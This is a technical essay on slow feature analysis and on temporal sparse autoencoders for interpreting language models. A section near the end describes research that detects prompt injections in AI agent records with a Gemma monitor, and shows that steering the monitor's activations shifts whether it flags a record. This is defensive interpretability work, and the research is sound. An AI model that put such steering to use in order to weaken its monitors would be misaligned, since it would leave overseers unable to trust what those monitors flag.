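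The slow features of a goal-seeking agent are flat around the goal, which is a disadvantage for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often has to estimate the value function, which is the reward the agent can expect from each state. This function peaks at the goal and changes quickly around it. When Schüler and colleagues fitted the value function with weighted sums of slow features, features from goal-directed movement gave larger errors than those from random movement. Features from an agent that avoided the goal usually gave the smallest errors, because they varied most near the goal.

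The effect may help explain why, as Schüler and colleagues report, an earlier attempt to train for slowness and reward together brought no significant benefit and sometimes did harm. Lange and colleagues avoided the problem by learning their features from random movement before training the agent.

Schüler and colleagues tested three remedies. The first made the agent choose more randomly where its choice matters little, which spreads its visits more evenly. The second gave less weight to common transitions, similar to the 2007 method for ignoring rapid turns. The third multiplied each feature's value in a state by √μᵢ after training. Combining the more random behaviour with the rescaling gave the best fit in most settings, and reweighting the transitions was never the best option.

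Rescaling does not restore the features that random movement would produce. In the three-room example it gives 0.41, −0.41 and −0.82, so the larger step is now between A and B. Rescaling also requires an estimate of how often the agent visits each state. Schüler and colleagues calculated these frequencies exactly from the known transition probabilities, but with camera images a user would first have to decide which images count as the same state.

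## Slowness in tools for reading language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation for every token, a vector of numbers that later layers use to predict what comes next. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers, so a document of 1,000 tokens gives a recording with 1,000 time steps and 2,304 channels. The topic of a document usually lasts for hundreds of tokens, while the word and its part of speech change at almost every step. Like the contrast between a toy's identity and the flickering pixels, this suggests looking for the topic among the slow functions of the activations.

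A language model computes each activation from the current token and all the earlier ones, so an activation, unlike a camera frame, can contain a summary of the text so far. A slow function of a single activation picks out information that the model maintains across tokens, which may not match what a reader would consider the topic.

Linear SFA would take little compute on these recordings, since the covariance matrix for Gemma has only 2.7 million distinct entries. Yet no published work seems to apply classical SFA to a language model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, compares the field's standard tool with PCA, ICA and another matrix method but has no section on SFA. The closest work is a post on the forum LessWrong, *the residual stream has a geometry of time*, which describes about 31 largely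 distinct slow directions in the activations. Shuffling the tokens within each document cut the top-decile timescale of the post's slow probes from 17 tokens to one, so the slowness depended on the order of the text and not only on its vocabulary.

One likely reason for the neglect is that a linear method can extract at most 2,304 uncorrelated outputs from 2,304 numbers, while many researchers think a language model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. The tools that do use slowness therefore start from a method without this limit.

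### Sparse autoencoders and the order of tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes a list of non-negative numbers *f* and reconstructs the activation from them:

*f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)
*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of *D* is a dictionary direction, and σ sets all but the largest values to zero. A typical SAE for Gemma has 16,384 directions, of which about 20 are active at any token. Researchers call the entries of *f* features, although they are not outputs of SFA. A person or another language model names a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active.

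SAE training minimises the reconstruction error summed over tokens, so shuffling the tokens in the training data would not change the objective. The same is true of PCA. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, describe this as a hidden assumption. In probabilistic terms, an SAE looks for the most likely codes, assuming that each token's code is independent of the others and that the number of active features has the same distribution throughout the text. They found that real activations violate both assumptions, because neighbouring activations are strongly correlated and the number of dimensions in which activations vary grows steadily with position in the text.

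SAEs trained this way often learn very local patterns. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) searched one public SAE and found dozens of features for the word "the". They argue that the language model represents broader meaning, but that the SAE's training method is biased towards shallow patterns.

Some evidence suggests that longer-lasting information lies behind ordinary SAE features. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long an activation stays aligned with a feature's direction after the feature fires. The alignment decays as a power of the distance in tokens, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and about 0.9 in documents made by joining sentences from different sources. Between one and 100 tokens after the feature fires, the alignment falls to 23% of its value in natural documents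 and to about 2% in the joined ones. The alignment therefore depends on the context of the whole document as well as on continuity within a sentence.

However, this information improves reconstruction only slightly. When Luo and colleagues used the features from one token earlier to correct an SAE's output, they removed 0.4% of the remaining error on Gemma and at most 0.9% on Pythia-160M, a smaller model. An SAE trained only for reconstruction therefore gains little from representing this information separately.

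### Temporal SAEs

Before training, a Temporal SAE divides its dictionary into a high-level group, which contains the first 20% of the features, and a low-level group, which contains the rest. The high-level group has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can alone, and the two groups together have to reconstruct it more accurately. This nested arrangement comes from an earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE. Bhalla and colleagues added a loss that rewards the high-level group for staying similar from one token to the next.

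Each training batch contains *N* pairs of neighbouring tokens, mostly from different texts. Let *z*ᵢ be the high-level code of a token and *z*′ᵢ the code of the token before it. The loss for that pair is

−log( exp *s*(*z*ᵢ, *z*′ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*z*ᵢ, *z*′ⱼ) )

where *s* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point in the same direction and 0 for codes at right angles. A second term swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when a token's code resembles that of its own predecessor more than it resembles codes from the other pairs. Permutation-contrastive learning relies on a similar comparison.

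The comparison with other pairs guards against constant outputs. If every token had the same code, all the similarities would be 1 and the fraction would be 1/*N*. With 1,000 pairs, the loss would then be 6.9. The lowest possible loss is 5.9, reached when codes are identical within each pair and don't overlap between pairs. This range is narrow because SAE codes have no negative entries, so their similarity can't fall below zero. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a different formula might suit SAEs better.

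A Temporal SAE keeps SFA's preference for slowness and guards against constant outputs in its own way. It drops the decorrelation constraint, so two high-level features can fire together on every token without raising the loss. It splits features into two preset groups instead of ordering them by Δ-value. The loss applies to the high-level code as a whole, so individual features can still fluctuate. The loss also rewards anything that stays the same within a text and differs between texts, including style and formatting as well as topic.

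To see what the codes contain, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a representation. They used exam questions from the MMLU collection and had the probes identify each question's subject, the particular question, and each token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. Their reconstruction was almost as good. On Pythia, the Temporal SAE explained 94% of the variance, compared with 95% for the other two.

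The two groups specialised only partly. The high-level group contained more information about subject and context, but both groups contained similar amounts of information about parts of speech, so a high-level feature may still describe grammar.

### How smooth the features are

Bhalla and colleagues measure smoothness by finding the largest jump between neighbouring tokens for each feature that fires in a passage, relative to the change in the activation at that step, and averaging over features. A lower score means smoother features. On Gemma, the high-level group scored 0.10 and the low-level group 0.15. The Temporal SAE as a whole scored 0.13, the same as an ordinary SAE, so the contrastive loss seems mainly to have sorted smooth and rough features into separate groups.

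This score can differ greatly from the Δ-value. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its Δ-value is about 2, like that of noise, if it fires on isolated tokens, but about 0.04 if it fires in runs of 50 tokens. The largest jump is 1 in both cases, so the smoothness score is the same, provided the activation changes by similar amounts at those steps. Shrinking a feature's values also improves its smoothness score but not its Δ-value, because SFA rescales every output to unit variance.

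The high-level group was also smoother on three other measures, which use the whole signal and avoid the first problem. One of these uses wavelets to compare fast fluctuations with slow ones, and a lower score means a smoother signal. The high-level group scored 3.85 on it and the low-level group 13.96, while the corresponding groups of the Matryoshka SAE scored 7.94 and 9.17.

### What happens with a bare slowness penalty

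Bhalla and colleagues also tested variants of the method on Pythia. The table gives each variant's change from the standard Temporal SAE. A positive change is worse for smoothness and better for the three probing tasks.

| Variation | Smoothness of high-level group | Subject | Context | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-difference penalty instead of contrastive loss | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
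| Pairs use a random earlier token | 0 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half the features high-level | 0 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the features high-level | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The squared-difference penalty, ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖², is SFA's objective without its constraints. It gave worse results on subject and context, and even made the high-level features rougher. Bhalla and colleagues say the penalty imposes less structure on the high-level group, but this does not explain the roughness. The penalty may have been too weak relative to the reconstruction loss. Without a variance constraint, the network can also lower the penalty by shrinking the high-level values and leaving more of the reconstruction to the low-level group. The researchers tried only this simple version, so the result is not evidence against slowness combined with SFA's full constraints.

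The choice of time step affects what the features contain, as the second row shows. Pairing each token with one up to about 25 positions earlier helped the probes identify the question but made parts of speech harder to recover.

### Steering and inspecting data with Temporal SAEs

Researchers can also steer a model by increasing a feature's value while the model is writing. Bhalla and colleagues steered with 30 features at a wide range of strengths, and a larger language model graded whether the text contained the intended concept and whether it was coherent. The Temporal SAE gave a better trade-off between the two than the Matryoshka SAEs, including the best available public one. At high strengths, steering towards medical case reports still produced a readable case report with the Temporal SAE, but produced repeated digits with the Matryoshka SAE.

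Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with slow features works because it raises a feature throughout a passage, which is how a slow feature normally behaves. The comparison with the public SAE is somewhat unfair, as they acknowledge, because that SAE's features have narrower descriptions. A text can be close to the intended concept without matching the description.

In another application, they looked for features that were more active in chatbot answers that human raters had rejected than in those the raters preferred. Some were obviously relevant, such as features for crime and violence. Others, with names like "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", turned out to track answer length, since rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38. These names described the text reasonably well but didn't show why the features were more active in rejected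 answers.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues cite SFA among the methods from neuroscience that inspired their approach. Instead of rewarding slowness, they split each activation into a part that the context can account for and a part that is new:

*x*ₜ ≈ *D*(*p*ₜ + *n*ₜ)

An attention module computes the predictable code *p*ₜ from a weighted combination of the codes of earlier tokens. The novel code *n*ₜ is an ordinary sparse code for whatever remains. The method assumes independence over time only for the novel code.

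In Temporal Feature Analysis, reconstruction prevents both codes from being constant, because a constant output couldn't match changing activations. Nothing decorrelates the entries within either code, although the errors left by the two parts are roughly orthogonal. The method has two components instead of SFA's ordered list of features, and unlike SFA, it lets outputs depend on more than the current input.

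The argument for the split depends on how much of an activation its context can explain. Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the directions of the previous 500 and recovered up to 80% of the variance. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, 500 random directions would recover about 22%. But the projection uses the current activation to choose the best combination of past ones, so the 80% doesn't measure how well past activations predict the current one. When they trained the attention module alone, it explained 29% to 40% of the variance.

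In the full method, the predictable part makes up about 75–80% of the reconstruction's size but explains only 11–17% of the variance by itself. The novel part explains about 65%. This suggests that much of the predictable part is nearly the same at every token. SFA would subtract any constant component when it centres the data.

Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the activations into slow (low-frequency) and fast (high-frequency) parts with equal energy, then measured how similar each code was to each part. The measure is 1 when two representations have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

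| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The three SAEs differ in how they set small values to zero, but all of them mainly follow the fast half. The result for the predictable code is less surprising, because averaging over earlier tokens removes high frequencies. It is more useful to ask whether the code contains something a person would recognise.

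The clearest evidence comes from 50 stories that Lubana and colleagues had a language model write, with definite boundaries between events. The predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. The SAE codes showed little such difference, and in one story they grouped tokens by word, for example putting all the uses of "and" together.

A second test used garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb. The researchers compared 50 of these with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predictable codes of the subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions, while those between SAE codes varied a lot. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable code reflects the correct reading. However, a code that is less sensitive to individual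 words would also give stable similarities. Clustering the predictable codes of example sentences provides stronger evidence, because it grouped the words according to the correct reading.

In a third test, the model read a long random walk between words on an invented graph, so it could learn the graph only from the sequence. The predictable code recovered the graph's shape. Replacing one node's code with another's changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine nodes. With the other codes, this replacement did not work for any node.

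The method can be hard to train because the two parts compete to explain the same activation. In some runs with a Llama model, the novel part took over and left the predictable part useless. Switching to BatchTopK fixed this in the middle layers, but in a layer about four-fifths of the way through the model, the predictable part still did not dominate. Lubana and colleagues suspect that late layers discard context no longer needed to predict the next token.

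### Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues object that both earlier methods decide in advance which features should carry information over time. A Persistent SAE learns this for each feature instead. It computes a sparse value *a*ₜ from the current activation, as an ordinary SAE does, and then adds it to a decaying state:

*h*ₜ = λ*h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*a*ₜ

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Each feature has its own λ between 0 and 0.999. At λ = 0, the state is the current value. At λ = 0.9, the feature keeps 90% of its previous state at each token, so the effect of a single burst of activity halves in about seven tokens. The factor 1 − λ stops the state of a continuously active feature from growing without limit.

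Training does not reward slowness. It raises λ only if retaining a feature's past values helps reconstruct later activations, and this reconstruction requirement also prevents constant outputs. The method does not force features to be uncorrelated. They can be sorted by λ after training, but λ measures how long a feature retains its past values rather than how slowly its current value changes. Like Temporal Feature Analysis, the method drops slow feature analysis's requirement that each output depend only on the current input.

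In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, and 95% of features had a λ below about 0.44. Most features therefore lose more than half their state at every token. Changing the starting values or lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens barely affected these figures. Features in larger models kept their state for longer, with the median λ rising to 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may track context over longer distances, but they haven't tested this.

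They call the 1% of features with the highest λ slow and the half with the lowest λ fast. Calling them long-memory and short-memory features avoids confusion with SFA outputs. In Gemma, the long-memory features included ones for cosmology, ethnic conflict and the ecology of alpine meadows. Short-memory features responded to strings such as "all of" or the word "In" at the start of a sentence. Long-memory features fired relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, which other research suggests may help models combine information across a sentence.

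The states of the long-memory features changed very smoothly, scoring 0.03 on Gemma compared with 0.18 for short-memory features. But before averaging, the long-memory features' values scored 0.26, rougher than those of an ordinary SAE. The slowness therefore comes from the averaging, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. SFA was restricted to instantaneous functions to rule out this shortcut.

### Long memory and the subject of a text

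Luo and colleagues tested whether the averaged states were still useful by joining passages from exam questions on different subjects and training a probe to identify the current subject. The table shows the results on Gemma when the probe could use 1%, 10% or all of the features. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Representation | Variance explained | 1% | 10% | All |
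|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random features | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9, random features | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary SAE, averaged with learned λ, longest memory first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random features | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, longest memory first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The 1% of features with the longest memory did nearly as well as both the whole dictionary and features chosen using the subject labels. Adding learned memory to an already trained SAE didn't have this effect, so the benefit depends on learning the features and their timescales together.

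With all features available, though, averaging an ordinary SAE's features with λ = 0.9 gave the best result. This ruined the reconstruction, which matters to someone studying the model but not to someone who only wants to know the subject. A Persistent SAE has the advantage of concentrating the information in a small set of features while still reconstructing the activations well.

The long-memory features were harder to explain individually. Luo and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the passages where it was most active, then use the description to predict its activity elsewhere. On Gemma, long-memory features scored 0.79 and short-memory features 0.89. On Pythia, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93. But the test used the values before averaging, so it didn't measure how well anyone could explain the states, which contain most of the information about the subject. In one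 spliced text, the average similarity between tokens was 0.57 higher within subjects than across them when calculated from the states, but only 0.03 higher from the unaveraged values.

### Intervening in a monitoring model

Luo and colleagues also tried a practical task, detecting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. They ran Gemma on records of agents at work, trained a probe on its activations at the end of the suspicious text, and applied the same probe to activations up to 350 tokens later. All the attacks in the data had failed, so the probe couldn't rely on the agent doing something obviously harmful.

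Short-memory features and ordinary SAEs gave the best results at the end of the suspicious text. Further on, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the long-memory features kept a clearer signal. State carried over from the suspicious text may not explain that signal. The cosmology feature in Gemma has a λ of 0.92, so its state halves every eight tokens, and almost none would remain after 350 tokens. Unless the features that mattered have much higher coefficients, they must have fired again because the language model was still carrying the information. Luo and colleagues mention both possibilities.

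A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also intervened on the model's activations. They took the 128 features with the largest weights in each probe, multiplied each feature's dictionary direction by its weight, and added the results. Then they asked Gemma whether to flag the record and moved its activation along or against this combined direction by 10% of the activation's length. Long-memory features had the largest and most consistent effect on the model's preference for "yes" over "no" at every distance. The directions from ordinary SAEs had small effects or changed the answer the wrong way.

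This is good evidence that the combined direction influences the monitor's answer. But the direction uses 128 of the 164 long-memory features, so the result doesn't show what any one of them does. The intervention also changed only Gemma's judgement as a monitor, not the behaviour of the agent, a separate model whose actions were already recorded.

### Do the preset groups differ in persistence?

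Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that the high-level and low-level groups did not differ clearly in how long activations stayed aligned with their features. When they grouped the features of a Persistent SAE by λ, those with a higher λ consistently persisted longer. These results cast doubt on the main assumption behind a preset division, that the high-level group will learn the longer-lasting features.

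The smoothness scores for Temporal SAEs in the two papers agree for one model and conflict for the other.

| Model and source | High-level | Low-level | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia, Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Luo and colleagues found that the high-level group was the rougher of the two on Pythia. They don't discuss this reversal, and elsewhere they describe high-level features as smooth by design. Swapping their two figures would give 0.11 and 0.18, close to the original results, so the table may have them switched. The reversal could also reflect a real difference between the training runs. Luo and colleagues weighted the high-level group's reconstruction loss by 0.2 and the other loss by 0.8, while the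 formula that Bhalla and colleagues print weights them equally. Only another training run with published code could show which explanation is right.

Even where the smoothness scores agree, they don't contradict the finding about persistence, because they depend on the SAE's outputs rather than on how long the language model's activations stay aligned with a dictionary direction. The contrastive loss could make those outputs smoother without finding directions in which the model keeps information for longer.

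The papers also disagree about how well Temporal SAEs separate subjects. In two-dimensional plots of exam questions, Bhalla and colleagues saw strong clusters by subject in the high-level group. Luo and colleagues followed the same procedure but saw limited separation, and on Gemma only European history stood apart. Such plots depend on the settings and the sample, so the probing results are more reliable. However, neither team has exactly repeated the other's probing tests.

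Luo and colleagues also found that Temporal Feature Analysis explained less of the variance on Gemma than their own method, 62% compared with 73%. Lubana and colleagues had found Temporal Feature Analysis about level with ordinary SAEs, but they trained on a billion tokens, twice as many as Luo and colleagues. The extra training may matter because the method's attention module adds more than a billion parameters.

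### Averaging over a whole turn

A simpler approach is to average the activations before training the SAE. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, did this for each turn in a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Averaging removes detail that varies from token to token, and the SAE learns to reconstruct what remains.

None of SFA's constraints apply here. Each turn has a single code, so the code is constant within a turn, and nothing encourages it to change slowly from one turn to the next. The same code can't appear everywhere because the codes have to reconstruct many different turns.

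In one example, a chatbot wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the top features of an ordinary SAE covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, but a language model judge also rated turn-averaged features as describing turns more completely.

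Important features may not need to be smooth. In ordinary sparse autoencoders, features for broad concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of on adjacent tokens. Averaging over the turn picks up such a feature, but a loss that compares adjacent tokens would treat it as fast.

### Groups of features instead of ordered coordinates

These tools determine their axes without decorrelation or an ordering by slowness. SAEs rely mainly on sparsity instead. If one dictionary direction is enough to describe a token, rotating the axes would usually spread the description over several features, making the code less sparse. A similar argument applies to SlowVAE, except that it concerns the sparsity of changes over time.

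Several features can follow the same slow signal even when features are sparse. Luo and colleagues paired each feature in a Persistent SAE with the eight features that most often fired within 16 tokens of it. Some of these groups had recognisable topics, such as sport, clinical studies and family. The researchers then compared feature activity when a new document continued the subject of the previous one and when it changed the subject. A feature's partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. The feature itself showed a smaller difference, and random features with similar activity and memory showed none.

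Luo and colleagues conclude that information about the subject is spread across groups of features. Similarly, in the SFA experiments, several outputs together distinguished the objects. A long-memory feature that someone names "cosmology" may therefore be one of several overlapping signs of that subject.

Linear SFA could help measure this overlap. For the 164 long-memory features in Gemma, it would need only two 164-by-164 matrices. If a few of its outputs were much slower than the rest, the group would contain fewer separate slow signals than it has features. These outputs would probably be harder to name than the original features, because each would mix many dictionary directions.

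## When a slow feature is an artefact or a nuisance

A feature can have a low Δ-value and still not be worth naming. Some slow features appear only in the recording that SFA learned from. Others appear in every new recording but track something real and irrelevant, such as the camera warming up as it runs.

### Features that only measure elapsed time

In the 2003 analysis of optimal free responses, Wiskott worked out which outputs would be slowest if they could be any signals at all, whatever the input. For a recording that starts at time *t*₀ and lasts for a time *D*, they are

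*y*ⱼ(*t*) = √2 cos(*j*π(*t* − *t*₀)/*D*)

The first feature is half a cosine wave, which falls from 1.41 at the start to −1.41 at the end. Each value corresponds to one moment in the recording, so the feature encodes elapsed time. Its Δ-value of (π/*D*)² is the lowest any output can have. The remaining features are harmonics of the first, because elapsed time behaves like a uniformly distributed source that moves at constant speed.

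SFA returns these curves when its family of functions is too rich for the length of the recording. With 1,000 frames, each output is a list of 1,000 numbers. If the expansion supplies 999 independent zero-mean lists, their weighted sums can produce every zero-mean list of that length, including the cosine. A second-degree expansion of fifty inputs has 1,325 coordinates, so SFA would return these curves even if all fifty inputs were pure noise.

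Overfitting starts well before that point. For noise with *K* coordinates and *N* samples, both large, the correlation between successive values of the slowest feature is about √(*c*(2 − *c*)), where *c* = *K*/*N*, even though the true correlation is zero.

| Coordinates per 1,000 samples of noise | Δ-value on the training data | Δ-value on new noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 2 |
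| 500 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 999 | 0.00001 | 2 |

Real recordings are easier to overfit than noise because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The number of coordinates should therefore be small compared with the number of independent stretches of recording, not just the number of frames.

The check in the last column of the table is to apply the learned functions to a new sequence without retraining, rescale each output to unit variance and recompute its Δ-value. The new sequence has to be a separate recording, or at least a distant part of the same one. Random held-out frames from the same recording don't work, because each has near-identical neighbours in the training data, so an overfitted function that tracks elapsed time can still give it roughly the right value.

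Training on many short sequences produces a different artefact. Suppose someone runs SFA on a thousand documents and ignores the changes from one document to the next. The slowest possible output is then constant within each document, with a Δ-value of zero. A flexible enough function can achieve this by giving every document its own number. Such a feature is easy to mistake for topic because it changes only between documents, but it would fluctuate within new ones.

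The recording schedule can affect how even input-dependent features are ranked. Wiskott considered patterns that appear one at a time with blank intervals between them. The ideal response to a pattern is half a sine wave over the time it is visible, with a Δ-value proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is that time. If one pattern were shown for 85 steps and another for 40, the first two outputs would therefore both respond to the longer one. Wiskott found no clear sign of this effect in simulations with presentations of 70 to 85 steps, and suggests that the network was not powerful enough to reach the theoretical optimum.

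### Sinusoids from smooth data

PCA can produce the same clock, although it ignores the order of the samples. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes *n* independent random steps in a space with far more than *n* dimensions. They proved that its projection onto the *k*th principal component at step *t* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*), which is the *k*th free response. The *k*th component accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

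This happens because random steps in so many dimensions are almost exactly at right angles to one another. The covariance between two positions on the walk then depends only on when they occurred, and the variance of each component is inversely proportional to the Δ-value of its curve. The directions of largest variance are therefore also the slowest, and they encode only elapsed time.

A plot of the first component against the second is a parabola, as with the two harmonics in the tray example. Any such random walk would produce this curve, even though it looks like a trajectory that sets out, turns and comes back. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that the components are still sinusoids if the walk has momentum or a pull towards the origin, although a strong pull spreads the variance more evenly across the components. The variances they measured for the training of a large image classifier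 resembled those of a random walk with drift. Language model activations have thousands of dimensions and are strongly correlated between neighbouring tokens, so they could produce similar curves over a single document.

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA also produces oscillating components from signals other than random walks, such as those that are smooth or are shifted copies of one another. In a discussion of that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that very different datasets can yield similar components, so the shape of a component is weak evidence about its origin.

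*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains what happens with shifted copies. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal *z*, but neuron *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is approximately

*a*ᵢ*z*(*t* + τᵢ) ≈ *a*ᵢ*z*(*t*) + *a*ᵢτᵢ*z*′(*t*)

The population now varies in two directions, one for the signal and one for its rate of change, although there is only one signal. The two are uncorrelated if *z* ends at the level where it began, so linear SFA could return both, with *z* first. Extended SFA would not remove the extra feature, because *z*′ isn't a function of the current value of *z*. (On the way up and on the way down, the same *z* goes with opposite slopes.)

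### Surrogate data with matched smoothness

One can test whether smoothness alone explains a feature by repeating the whole analysis on surrogate data, which are artificial recordings as smooth as the real one but without the structure of interest. Shuffling the samples is a poor way to make surrogates because it turns every channel into noise, and almost any smooth recording looks slow compared with noise. Even a random walk would have passed the shuffling test in the LessWrong post on language model activations.

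A better method splits each channel into sine waves, keeps their strengths, shifts each one by a random amount and adds them up again. This preserves each channel's correlation with itself at every delay. Using the same shift for a given frequency in all channels also preserves the correlations between channels. Linear SFA uses only these correlations, so it returns the same Δ-values as it does for the real data. Testing linear SFA therefore requires independent shifts for each channel. If the real data then give a much slower feature than the surrogates do, the feature depends on how the channels vary together. Shared shifts are useful for testing nonlinear SFA, since they preserve only what a linear method could have found.

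*Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* applies similar reasoning to rotating patterns in neural activity, comparing the real data with permuted data with and without matched covariances. *Stratified Palliobulbar and Midbrain Circuits Control the Timing and Acoustics*, a 2026 study of learned vocalisations, describes a test of the correlation between the first principal component of neural activity and loudness, using 1,000 shuffled versions of the recordings. The researchers recomputed the component for each shuffle, so the shuffled data had the same chance of yielding a good component as the real data. But the shuffle preserved bursts of activity and cut the rest into pieces of one to five milliseconds, which would have destroyed most slower fluctuations. The test therefore can't show whether some other slow signal would have correlated with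 loudness just as well.

Two unrelated slow signals often correlate by chance. If both stay roughly constant for 500 tokens at a time, a text of 10,000 tokens contains only about 20 independent stretches, and chance correlations of around 0.2 are normal. If every token were counted as a separate observation, the expected chance correlation would be about 0.01, and 0.2 would look like strong evidence. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, warn economists about the same problem in the covariance matrices of many slowly changing series. A slow feature's correlation with topic labels therefore needs to be compared with the correlations that equally slow surrogate signals produce.

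### Slow signals that nobody wants

New recordings and surrogates don't protect against real nuisances. Suppose a camera films the toy for 30,000 frames while the picture slowly brightens and the toy swings from side to side 50 times. Linear SFA returns the brightness first. An unrestricted SFA would also return its harmonics, the *j*th of which completes *j*/2 cycles during the recording, so 99 functions of brightness would come before the toy's position. If the camera warms up the same way every day, these features will be just as slow in tomorrow's recording.

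Token position is a similar nuisance in text. It rises steadily through every document, so a feature that follows it will generalise perfectly. A user can check for this by plotting each slow feature, averaged over many sequences, against token position or elapsed time. If a feature follows either one, the user can subtract each expanded coordinate's average at each position and run SFA again. This also removes part of any real factor that depends on position, such as the difference between an article's introduction and its conclusion.

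Technical settings can also affect which slow signal comes first. In *How slow is slow?*, Konen and Koch (2009) generated an erratic series whose hidden parameter was the sum of two sine waves, one about nine times faster than the other. They combined 19 successive values into each input. When both waves were slow, the first feature followed their sum (correlation 0.996). When both were four times faster, it followed only the slower wave (correlation 0.997).

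Widening the window had a similar effect. At an intermediate speed, the whole parameter changed as fast as a sine wave with 127 cycles over the recording, while its slow part had 19 cycles. The first feature was equivalent to 124 cycles with ten values per input and 23 with 30 values. Someone naming the feature would therefore have described a different signal with each window. In a more regular series, one setting gave an output equivalent to only 14 cycles, slower than anything in the hidden parameter. Konen and Koch don't explain this, but overfitting is a possible cause, since that setting expands to 495 coordinates.

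When the slow wave came first, the fast wave usually appeared only around the fifth or tenth feature. The next few features after the first were about as slow and may have been harmonics of the slow wave. No later feature could match the whole parameter, because it would have been correlated with the first, which SFA doesn't allow.

### Meaningful factors that change quickly

Optimising for slowness can miss the factor of interest. In speech, the speaker stays the same for a long time while the phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words, change rapidly. Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke (2024), in *Learning predictable factors from sequences*, compared a network trained for slowness with one that has a separate module for predicting how its representation will change. On recordings of people reading aloud, the slowness network learned representations that were useful for identifying speakers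 but not phonemes, while the predictive network's representations were useful for both. Mohammadi, Halvagal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about vision: an observer needs to recognise a dog, whose identity stays constant, but also needs to know its position and velocity to decide what to do.

Slow signals are predictable, but so are many signals that are not slow. The best linear prediction of a signal's next value from its current one explains (1 − Δ/2)² of the variance. This is 90% at a Δ-value of 0.1 and also at 3.9, where the signal nearly reverses at every step. A sine wave that repeats every four steps has a Δ-value of 2, the same as noise, but two earlier values predict it exactly.

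Some methods therefore look for predictability directly. *Graph-based Predictable Feature Analysis* (2016) proposes one and describes two others. Forecastable component analysis looks for signals whose power is concentrated in a few frequencies, since noise spreads its power evenly. Predictable feature analysis looks for signals that a weighted sum of past values predicts well. The paper treats slow features as a special case of predictable ones. *Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle* uses information theory to relate linear SFA to the prediction of future inputs.

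Slowness, the simpler criterion, may often be good enough. Weghenkel and Wiskott compared it with predictability in 2018 and, according to the published reviews of *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, found no advantage for predictability on a large set of real-world data. The reviewers used this result to argue that a model of vision based on prediction should be tested against one based on slowness. The result also supports using SFA in place of methods that search for predictable signals. It is compatible with the speech experiment, which measured whether a representation contained particular labelled factors, because the most predictable signals in a recording may well be slow ones even if a listener cares more about the phonemes.

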